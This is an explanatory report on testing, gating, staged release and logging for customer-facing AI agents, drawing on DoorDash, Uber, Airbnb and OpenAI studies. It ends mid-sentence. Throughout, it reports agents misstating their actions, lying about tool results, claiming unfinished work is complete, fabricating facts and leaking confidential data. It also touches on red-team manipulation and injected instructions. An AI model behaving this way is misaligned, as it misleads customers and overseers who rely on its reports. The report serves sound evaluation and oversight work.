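# Output gates, testing, staged release and logging for customer-facing AI agents

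## What customer-facing agents get wrong and where a reply can be stopped

A customer-facing agent is a system built on a large language model that answers an organisation's customers or users directly. It often has access to customer records and to tools, which are functions it can call to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Some of its replies are harmful statements, meaning they mislead, endanger or insult someone, or wrongly commit someone to something. A reply counts as harmful even if the user provoked it.

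Organisations have four controls against such replies. They can test a version of the agent before release, release it to a few people first, add an output gate (a check that can stop a reply before the customer sees it), and keep a log for later review. How much each control helps depends on what makes a reply harmful and when anyone could have known that it was.

### How a reply reaches the customer

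*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI support agent at DoorDash, an American delivery company, handles a courier's question. Couriers tend to explain a problem over several messages, so the system first condenses the conversation into a short statement of the issue. It then searches for similar past cases that a help article resolved, and copies the matching articles into the model's instructions. The model drafts a reply, and a gate compares the draft with the articles. The draft goes out only if it passes. Otherwise the system can try again or pass the conversation to a human employee, which is called a handoff. Early errors carry over into later steps, because a bad summary leads the system to retrieve the wrong article, and the model may then follow that article faithfully.

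Newer agents also take actions. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) includes a test conversation in which a simulated customer is missing three cookies and some pulled pork. The agent fetches the delivery details and policy guidelines, asks which items are missing, then calls more tools to check the order's fraud status and determine what it may offer. The customer chooses a $55 refund over credits or a redelivery. The agent calls the tool that accepts this option, and only then tells the customer that the refund will go through.

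The tools in that test were mock-ups. With live tools, the refund would already have been issued by the time a gate checked the reply mentioning it. Blocking the reply would not reverse the refund, and would only keep the customer from hearing about it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, therefore counts checks on tool calls as output guardrails, alongside checks on replies. Not every gate covers both. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the two gates that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its agents. One checks the customer's message and the other checks the final reply, but neither inspects the steps in between.

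For every interaction, Uber logs the gate's decision, the policy version it applied, the time it took and the outcome. It keeps the text for only a sample of interactions.

### What a checker needs to know

DoorDash graded the cookie conversation with an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's replies against a written standard. The judge passed the conversation for empathy and for not inventing facts, but failed it for breaking policy. Nobody could tell from the transcript alone which rule the agent broke, so a checker would also need the policy. Checking other harmful statements requires other kinds of knowledge.

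Abuse, such as a slur or a threat, is recognisable from the sentence that contains it. It also seems to be rare on ordinary service requests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 as retail and airline support agents for simulated customers, and all three got perfect marks for tone.

The agents did much worse on facts in the same runs. GPT-5 was the best of the three at keeping what it told customers consistent with the written policy, and did so in 83% of retail runs and 88% of airline runs. Mistral Large 3 faithfully reported the data it had retrieved in only 45% of airline runs, and its errors included made-up prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 was also the judge, which is a concern, though a manual check of 150 verdicts confirmed 89% of them. An invented refund policy can read exactly like a real one, so a checker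 needs the source documents to recognise it. The checker has to decide whether the reply is grounded, meaning that the documents or records the agent had support its factual claims.

For an agent with tools, those records include the list of what it did. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated companies, on employees' requests that often ended in a message to a customer. In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The system refuses the change, so a reply is false if it says the record was corrected, and only the refused tool call shows this. False claims about actions or records were the most common fault, appearing in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer.

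Another of their tasks shows why finding support in a record may not be enough. A customer writes in a support ticket that the company has approved a 20% credit, but a staff entry on a linked record says it has not. A reply confirming the credit would match the ticket and still be false, so the checker also has to identify which source is authoritative. Across all tasks, 40% of the answered runs contained a violation, and even the four best models had one in 22 to 24% of theirs. Sadon and colleagues designed the tasks to elicit violations, so these figures don't show how often an agent errs in live traffic.

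A reply can also be accurate and polite but still dangerous for the person reading it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. The model rated the advice 5 (safe) when it had no information about the user, but rated the same advice 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user with several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation or chronic illness.

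Those users were invented, but the effect holds for real ones. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. When their LLM judge rated each conversation on its own, it found about one in five high-risk. When it also considered what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe was unsafe for that person. Fitness advice changed most, from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest. No clinician graded the answers, and the numbers measure risk, not injury. A shop's agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale when a customer mentions a nut allergy and, ten messages later, asks which snack box to order.

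An agent can also give a competent answer to a question outside its job, as when a ride-booking assistant gives medical advice. To catch this, a checker needs a definition of the agent's scope. Pal and colleagues built a test set of about 2,200 messages, both requests and replies, for four agents with different jobs. They made some of the hardest cases by reassigning one agent's ordinary messages to another, such as a hotel booking handled by a bank's assistant. A general-purpose judge with only a short description of the agent caught 92.6% of overt attacks but 57.3% of out-of-scope messages. Given a list of what the agent may do, revised after a look at the errors, it caught 93.5% of the out-of-scope messages. With a list of forbidden things instead, it caught 14.5%, which is understandable because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. The labels came from the same list of permitted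 tasks that the best check enforced, so the comparison favours that check.

An agent's remit includes who may read which information. In 249 of the runs that Sadon and colleagues graded, the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. One example is a confidential score of how likely a customer was to leave, which can be correct and well grounded but should not be shown to the customer.

General-purpose filters usually lack this background. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 68 publicly documented failures of deployed chatbots, over a third of them misinformation, and ran ten moderation systems on the conversations. OpenAI's moderation service, which handles single messages, flagged 8 of the 68, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 33. GPT-4o, given the whole conversation and a description of each hazard, flagged 61. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute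 the filters' poor results to missing context, facts and company policy. That is plausible, but GPT-4o is also a far larger model than a typical filter, and the test does not separate the effect of model size from that of the added information. Companies can also be legally liable for what their chatbots say.

### When each control acts

Testing comes first. Each test applies to one version of the agent, meaning a particular combination of model, instructions, documents and tools. If a version fails, the company changes it or holds it back. Jia and colleagues write that at DoorDash, any edit to the agent's instructions triggers a set of tests, and a failure blocks the edit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader review that combines targeted tests, red teaming (attempts by testers to make the system fail) and a simulation of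 real use.

Staged release reduces the number of people exposed to a change, but it doesn't make the replies any safer for those who are. According to Gong and Bamba, DoorDash used to release a change to a small share of users, often 1%, and read the transcripts by hand before releasing it more widely.

An output gate checks a single reply after the agent drafts it and before the customer sees it. It can stop a harmful sentence that no tester foresaw, but the customer has to wait for the check. Pal and colleagues point out that a check that can block a reply cannot run in the background while the agent carries on, because the reply must wait for the result. If the same check runs after the reply is sent, it is a form of logging.

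Logging alone cannot prevent the first harmful reply of a given kind, because the customer has already read it by the time anyone reviews the log. If the agent has wrongly told a customer that the warranty covers water damage, the company can send a correction, and a quick one may arrive before the customer relies on the mistake. Logging can help prevent later replies of the same kind if somebody finds the first and acts on it. DoorDash adds newly found problems to its test set, so later versions have to pass tests for them.

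### Counting errors

Suppose a retailer's support agent sends 1,000,000 replies a month, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful when no control is in place. The share of replies that are harmful before a given check is called the base rate. Here it gives 1,000 harmful replies and 999,000 acceptable ones. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful replies it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable replies it stops.

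Pal and colleagues put their gates' production error rates at under 2% for misses and under 1% for false blocks. Suppose the retailer's gate has a miss rate of exactly 2% and a false-block rate of exactly 1%. It stops 980 of the 1,000 harmful replies and lets 20 through. It also stops 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so roughly ten of every eleven replies it stops are fine. This happens even with a good gate because acceptable replies outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. The gate also makes harmful replies rarer for any later check. About 1 in 49,000 of the replies it sends is harmful, so an employee reading sent replies at random from the log would have to read about that many, on average, to find one.

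The retailer cannot work out these error rates by counting blocked replies. Pal and colleagues warn against this because the rates require examples whose correct verdict is known or that someone has judged independently. A check's miss rate also depends on what it is used to catch. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests in which Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of one curated set of violations, with a false-block rate of 9%. On attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, it missed 46%, with a false-block rate of 10%.

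### Expected harm

Kempermann and colleagues gave their judge a standard risk matrix, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. For an agent that sends many replies, the same idea becomes a product of four terms:

**expected harm = replies × base rate × share not stopped × severity**

Severity is the average harm done by a harmful reply that reaches a customer, in money or any other unit. Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of harmful replies that customers receive. For the retailer, that is 1,000 a month without controls. The table shows the effect of each control used alone.

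| Control | Term it changes | Example for the retailer | Harmful replies received in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Base rate | Testers find and fix the cause of half the harmful replies before release | 500 |
| Staged release | Replies sent by the new version | 1% of traffic goes to the new version | 10 from the new version |
| Output gate | Share not stopped | The gate has a 2% miss rate | 20 |
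| Logging and review | Base rate of later replies | Reviewers find the cause, and the company removes it after 10 of 30 days | About 333 |

For the staged-release row, the retailer has to calculate the harm from each version separately, because the other 99% of traffic still goes to the old version, which has its own base rate. Logging can also lower severity if a correction reaches the customer in time. The product leaves out the 9,990 acceptable replies that the gate stops, so the retailer has to count the harm from stopping them separately.

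Averages can mislead when some harmful replies are much worse than others. Suppose 900 of the retailer's 1,000 harmful replies are wrong statements about refunds, each doing 1 unit of harm, and 100 are dangerous advice, each doing 100 units. The total is 10,900 units. A gate that catches every false refund statement but none of the dangerous advice has a miss rate of only 10%, but it lets through 10,000 units, or 92% of the harm. The retailer should therefore calculate the product separately for each type of harmful statement, using that type's miss rate and severity, and add the results.

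## Testing an agent with simulated customers

The simplest way to test an agent is to keep a list of questions with approved answers and run through it before each release. This suits software that gives the same output every time. DoorDash's older support system was a decision tree, so a developer who changed one branch could trace what would happen to customers on it (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*). With a language model, developers can't trace the effect of a change this way, and an edit that improves answers about late deliveries may worsen answers about missing items.

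### Where fixed question lists fall short

An agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. Some tasks came from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Each task got a consistency score, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including those released in mid-2026. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also altered the results, for some models much more than for others. Running each test once therefore proves little, because an agent that gets a warranty question wrong one time in five will still pass a single try 80% of the time.

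Other failures appear only after several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), scores fell by 39% on average when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. In *ToolTurns* (2026), newer models still scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up request than on the opening one. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. Part of the drop may come from the grading, because the judge did not see what the agent's tools had returned earlier in the conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that models treat something the user mentioned and then dropped as if it still applied. An agent that does this could cancel an order that the customer asked about cancelling but then decided to keep.

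A fixed list is bad at finding such failures because what a customer says next depends on what the agent has just said. In a test conversation that Gong and Bamba published, a simulated customer whose order never arrived chooses an $18 refund over $18 in credits, but the agent issues the credits. When the customer objects, the agent admits the mistake and says it cannot turn the credits into a refund. A test that stopped once the agent had offered the refund would have passed the agent.

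### How DoorDash's simulator works

DoorDash builds each test from a past support conversation. A language model reads the transcript, the order details and any messages between the customer and the courier, then writes a scenario. The scenario records what happened to the customer, what they want (a full refund, for example) and how they behave, such as "confused, polite, patient". Each transcript produces one scenario, so a developer can trace a failure back to the real case.

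A language model then plays the customer. Its opening message comes from real conversations. After each reply, it assesses whether the agent has addressed the problem, whether it needs more information and whether the conversation is repeating itself. It then answers, pushes back or asks for a human, though it usually asks for a human only after the agent has been unhelpful several times. Developers can also script the customer's side to test a particular flow.

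During a simulated conversation, the agent needs orders to look up and refunds to issue. DoorDash labels every simulated conversation, and software that detects the label sends the agent's tool calls to a mock server instead of the live systems. The server can return a fraud flag or an extremely late delivery on demand. Often it mixes current delivery data with details from the old case and shifts the timestamps to keep the timing consistent. This lets DoorDash test cases that its earlier tools could not handle, such as high-value refunds. But the mock server returns only what somebody designed it to return, so these tests will not reveal a fault in the real refund service.

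Finally, LLM judges grade the transcript. Each judge checks one thing, such as whether the agent followed policy. It receives the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results, plus the policy if needed, and returns a pass or fail with its reasoning. By January 2026, DoorDash had more than 50 of these checks and could run over 200 conversations in under five minutes.

### The 90% cut in hallucinations

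DoorDash's main published success concerns hallucinations (ungrounded statements). Employees who read early conversations noticed that the agent misread data fields and suggested policies that did not exist. Warne and colleagues suspected that the agent was given too much raw data. They added a step that condenses the tool results into a structured summary, and tried dozens of versions. Some summaries left out details the agent needed, and others were still too cluttered to help.

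Warne and colleagues tested the versions on scenarios built from the failed conversations. They ran the unmodified agent on the scenarios first. Replies vary, so some old failures would pass on a second try without any fix. The redesign cut hallucinations in simulation by 90%, and they write that the result "carried over into production".

DoorDash does not publish the rates behind that percentage, the number of conversations or the figure for live traffic. A fall from 50% to 5% and a fall from 1% to 0.1% are both 90% cuts, but the first leaves far more customers misled. The scenarios were based on cases where the agent had already failed, so the rate on this test set is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary traffic.

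DoorDash also monitors live conversations with the same judges that it uses in simulation. If a judge misses one kind of invented policy in simulation, it will miss that kind in live conversations too, and the two measurements will agree. The improvement is probably real, but the only evidence for its size in production is the company's own claim.

### Comparing simulated and live conversations

In June 2026 Gong and Bamba compared the simulator with live traffic for the feature that answers questions about order status. The simulator produced 302 conversations in five minutes, and 46% of them escalated, which generally means a handoff. DoorDash then sent 1% of live traffic to the feature, which produced 175 conversations in seven hours, and 44% of them escalated.

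Gong and Bamba conclude that the simulated conversations are representative, but samples of this size leave a lot of room for error. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

**√(0.46 × 0.54 / 302 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 175) ≈ 0.047**

The observed difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) from about −7 to +11 points, so the simulator's true escalation rate could be anywhere from 7 points below the live rate to 11 points above it. To narrow the interval to 2 points on either side, DoorDash would need about 4,750 simulated conversations and as many live ones. At the same speeds, the simulated ones would take about 80 minutes and the live ones about eight days.

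Even an exact match would be weak evidence about harmful statements, which are much rarer than escalations. If the retailer ran the same comparison with five agent replies in each conversation, and 1 reply in 1,000 were harmful, it would expect 1.5 harmful replies in the 302 simulated conversations and 0.9 in the 175 live ones, too few to compare. Harmful replies also don't always lead to escalations. A customer who wrongly believes that a refund is on its way has no reason to ask for a human, so an agent that makes more false promises could even have a lower escalation rate.

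### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. The table shows how one simulated customer differed from the people.

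| Customer messages that | GPT-4o as the customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while real customers often wait for the agent to ask. GPT-4o is an old model, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

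The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. Real customers make such mistakes too, so an agent has to cope with them.

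Simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. Among American participants, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The people in both studies were playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from them too. DoorDash bases its simulated customers' stories and temperaments on real transcripts, which may make them more lifelike, but it has not published a similar comparison. More detailed instructions may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

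Old transcripts are also limited because the customers in them were reacting to an older agent. A new version may say things that none of those customers had to answer. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a dataset of over 4,000 conversations between people and shopping assistants, supports a test of whether a simulated customer still reacts realistically when the assistant behaves unexpectedly.

### Whether an LLM judge can catch another model's mistakes

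If one language model invents a refund policy, another model grading the conversation may find it just as plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models share mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, weaker models got too much credit because the answer key contained some of the same mistakes. Paying for a better judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges and a cheaper kind of grading model made many of the same errors, and still did with each vendor's higher-tier model.

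Warne and colleagues reply that checking is easier than answering. The agent has to handle whatever a customer brings up, while the judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent told the customer about all the options. This argument is convincing when the judge is given the evidence. The models that Kim and colleagues studied had to rely on their training, whereas DoorDash's judge can compare the conversation with the written policy and the tool results.

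The advantage is less dependable when a judge relies on memory. In experiments reported in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models were better at verifying facts than at producing them only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range. Narrow questions also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A judge asked only whether the agent listed every snack box will pass a reply that lists them all but ignores the customer's nut allergy.

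A company can measure how far to trust a judge by comparing its grades with people's. At DoorDash, people label a sample of conversations as pass or fail, and the judge grades the same sample. The team calculates the judge's precision (the share of reported failures that were real) and recall (the share of real failures that were reported). They read the judge's reasoning in the cases where its grade differed from the human label, rewrite its instructions, and repeat the process until both figures are high enough. DoorDash does not publish the threshold or the accuracy of its judges.

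An imperfect judge also distorts the totals. Suppose a judge misses 30% of bad conversations and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 5% of conversations are bad, it fails 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which in terms of failures is

**true share bad = (share failed − share of good ones wrongly failed) / (1 − share of bad ones missed − share of good ones wrongly failed)**

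In the example, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 5%.

Without the correction, comparisons before and after a fix can mislead. If the company cuts bad conversations by 90%, from 5% to 0.5% of the total, the judge still fails 10.3% of conversations, a drop of only about a fifth. If DoorDash's 90% cut is a fall in the share of conversations its judge failed, then the share of conversations that are good but wrongly failed can be at most a tenth of the share the judge failed at the start. The judge could still miss any number of hallucinations.

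The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels used to calculate it. In one example with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues find that it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also advises against reusing one calibration for different models without justification. A judge may make different errors on a new version of the agent, for instance because the new version phrases things differently.

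### How Airbnb's practice compares

*Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes how Airbnb tests its language-model features, including customer support. Before anyone writes an LLM judge, someone reads about 100 outputs and sorts the mistakes by type. Ordinary code then catches simple faults such as broken formatting, and LLM judges assess quality. Girme and colleagues recommend three to five well-calibrated judges over 20 to 30 noisy ones. DoorDash's suite, by contrast, has more than 50 checks, though it has to cover many different features. Girme and colleagues also advise using a different model for the judge than for the agent. Findings by Kim and colleagues suggest this helps only partly.

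Airbnb calibrates a judge on 50 to 100 labelled examples and aims for a percentage agreement with experts in the high 80s or 90s. The examples have to include bad ones, because if 95% of a sample is good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time. In a fictionalised case, a judge that checks answers against their sources agrees with a product manager only 78% of the time, because it marks accurate paraphrases as failures. Clearer instructions and added examples raise agreement to 88%.

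In *building production ready agentic systems*, the online-shop platform Shopify uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance. Its judges' kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for people.

Agreement rates measured on small samples are imprecise. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) reports 88% agreement on hallucinations in support cases, based on 60 replies. The 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 94%. DoorDash and Airbnb both describe adjusting a judge until it agrees with a labelled set, but neither mentions using a separate set for the final check, so agreement on new conversations is likely to be somewhat lower.

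A judge's scores also vary between runs on the same data. Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day* that this drift is about 1% at Airbnb, where the real improvements are only 1 to 3%. Airbnb therefore stores each verdict and reuses it when the same output recurs. This makes comparisons repeatable, but it also preserves wrong verdicts. Reusing verdicts would help DoorDash less, because a simulated customer makes almost every conversation new. Airbnb also runs a small set of inputs through its entire production path, including some like those that caused past incidents. This can expose faults between components that mocked tools would hide.

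### Red teaming

Simulated customers imitate past customers, most of whom were not trying to trick the agent. Red teamers do try, and at the retailer one might pose as a store manager or spend twenty messages talking the agent into a 90% discount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key advantage of red teams over fixed benchmarks is that they can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing.

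If an attack works, the company knows that the agent can fail in that way, and can fix the fault and add the attack to its tests. But the company still doesn't know how often customers will run into the failure, because the testers chose the messages most likely to cause it.

The success rate also depends on how many times the testers try. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 500 against the same agent has about a 99% chance. More generally, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that the observed failure rate depends on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often cannot show which of two systems is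 safer.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results can change with the red team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds. Kaur suggests judging a failed attack by how differently the method performs against safe and unsafe systems. If the method breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a failed attempt leaves the odds unchanged. A company rarely knows these rates for its own red team, but it could get a rough idea by planting some faults in a test version of the agent and counting how many the team finds.

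## What clean tests and replayed conversations say about rare failures

A clean test run puts an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit is high when the number of tests is small.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gives a harmful reply with probability p, and the retailer runs n independent tests. Each test has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

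**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3 / n**

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time. The table applies the rule to the retailer's 1,000,000 replies a month.

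| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful replies a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

At the speed DoorDash reports for its simulator, 3,000 conversations would take about 75 minutes and 300,000 about five days. Meeting the conditions that the rule depends on is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

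A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need 4,700 tests to support the same claim. After fixing the fault, the developers need new tests to restore the original bound, because they have now adapted the agent to the 3,000 they already ran.

Clean runs also can't show which of two versions is safer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small coding model before and after extra training meant to stop it writing a particular security flaw. In 2,000 runs of each version they typically saw no failures, which gives both the same upper bound on the failure rate, 0.15%. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

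### When the rule fails

If the retailer writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, the 3,000 results are not all independent. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the scenario, the bound is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000. Mistakes do seem to cluster like this. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models many variants of the same school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They counted a failure only when the model's most common answer over repeated tries was wrong, so failures in single replies would probably cluster less.

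The tests must also resemble live traffic. Suppose 1% of the retailer's replies concern product recalls, the agent gets a tenth of those wrong, and no test mentions a recall. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, yet the agent could pass a million tests. Without other evidence about recalls, no number of these tests can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 in 100, because the agent might get every recall question wrong.

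As with red teaming, making tests harder than ordinary traffic helps find failures but not estimate how often they occur. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared methods of picking a small set of tests for AI agents. Picking tests by estimated difficulty exposed failures sooner than picking at random, but it did not help estimate the overall success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

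An imperfect grader weakens the bound further. If the grader misses a share m of harmful replies, a run with no reported failures supports only

**upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − m))**

If the grader misses 30% of harmful replies, 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound of about 1 in 700 on the rate of harmful replies, and the retailer needs about 4,300 to support 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the grader misses harmful replies at random. If it never recognises a certain kind of false promise, extra tests won't reveal promises of that kind.

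A grader can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly fails 1% of acceptable replies, it will flag about 30 replies in 3,000 tests and 3,000 in 300,000, even if the agent is perfect. Someone has to read every flagged reply. The retailer could instead subtract the expected number of false alarms, but it would need about 40,000 replies already labelled acceptable to estimate the 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and that margin is as large as the failure rate it wants to measure.

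### How OpenAI replays conversations

Real conversations are the obvious source of representative tests. OpenAI now replays them to a model before releasing it, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. At the retailer, a customer might ask where a kettle is, hear that it is late, and ask for a refund. The new model would get the conversation up to and including the refund request, but not the old agent's reply to it.

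An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track. For each kind OpenAI already tracks, an LLM judge grades the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same judge on real conversations with the new model. As at DoorDash, this check can't reveal harm that the judge misses both times.

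Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they made forecasts for 20 categories, some concerning content, such as harassment or sexual material, and others concerning dishonest behaviour, such as misstating what a tool returned. The category "claims background work" would include an agent that tells a customer it is still working on a refund when it is doing nothing.

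The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out conversations that had attached files, as well as traffic from OpenAI's API, which other companies use to run their own agents on its models. The results are therefore about general chat, not customer service.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, but replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance. For the earlier models, the team made its forecasts retrospectively.

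### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
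| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. If the retailer underestimated the rate of a harmful statement by the same factor, it would expect 17 cases a month and get 352.

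OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the three model changes. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast of how common each one is will correlate strongly with the real rates.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts taken from past failures. For content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

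The simulation's five extra successes came from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. The difficult-prompt tests for extremism had a 0.0% failure rate for every model, so they could not predict a change in either direction, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the 92% and 54% figures make this look more certain than it is.

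For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). The simulation had looked better in this comparison until the team found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

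The simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a company cannot use this to decide when to trust a forecast, because it finds out only after release which rates have changed.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not run the model as it runs in production. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period in production, as well as on the older ones. The total error is then a product:

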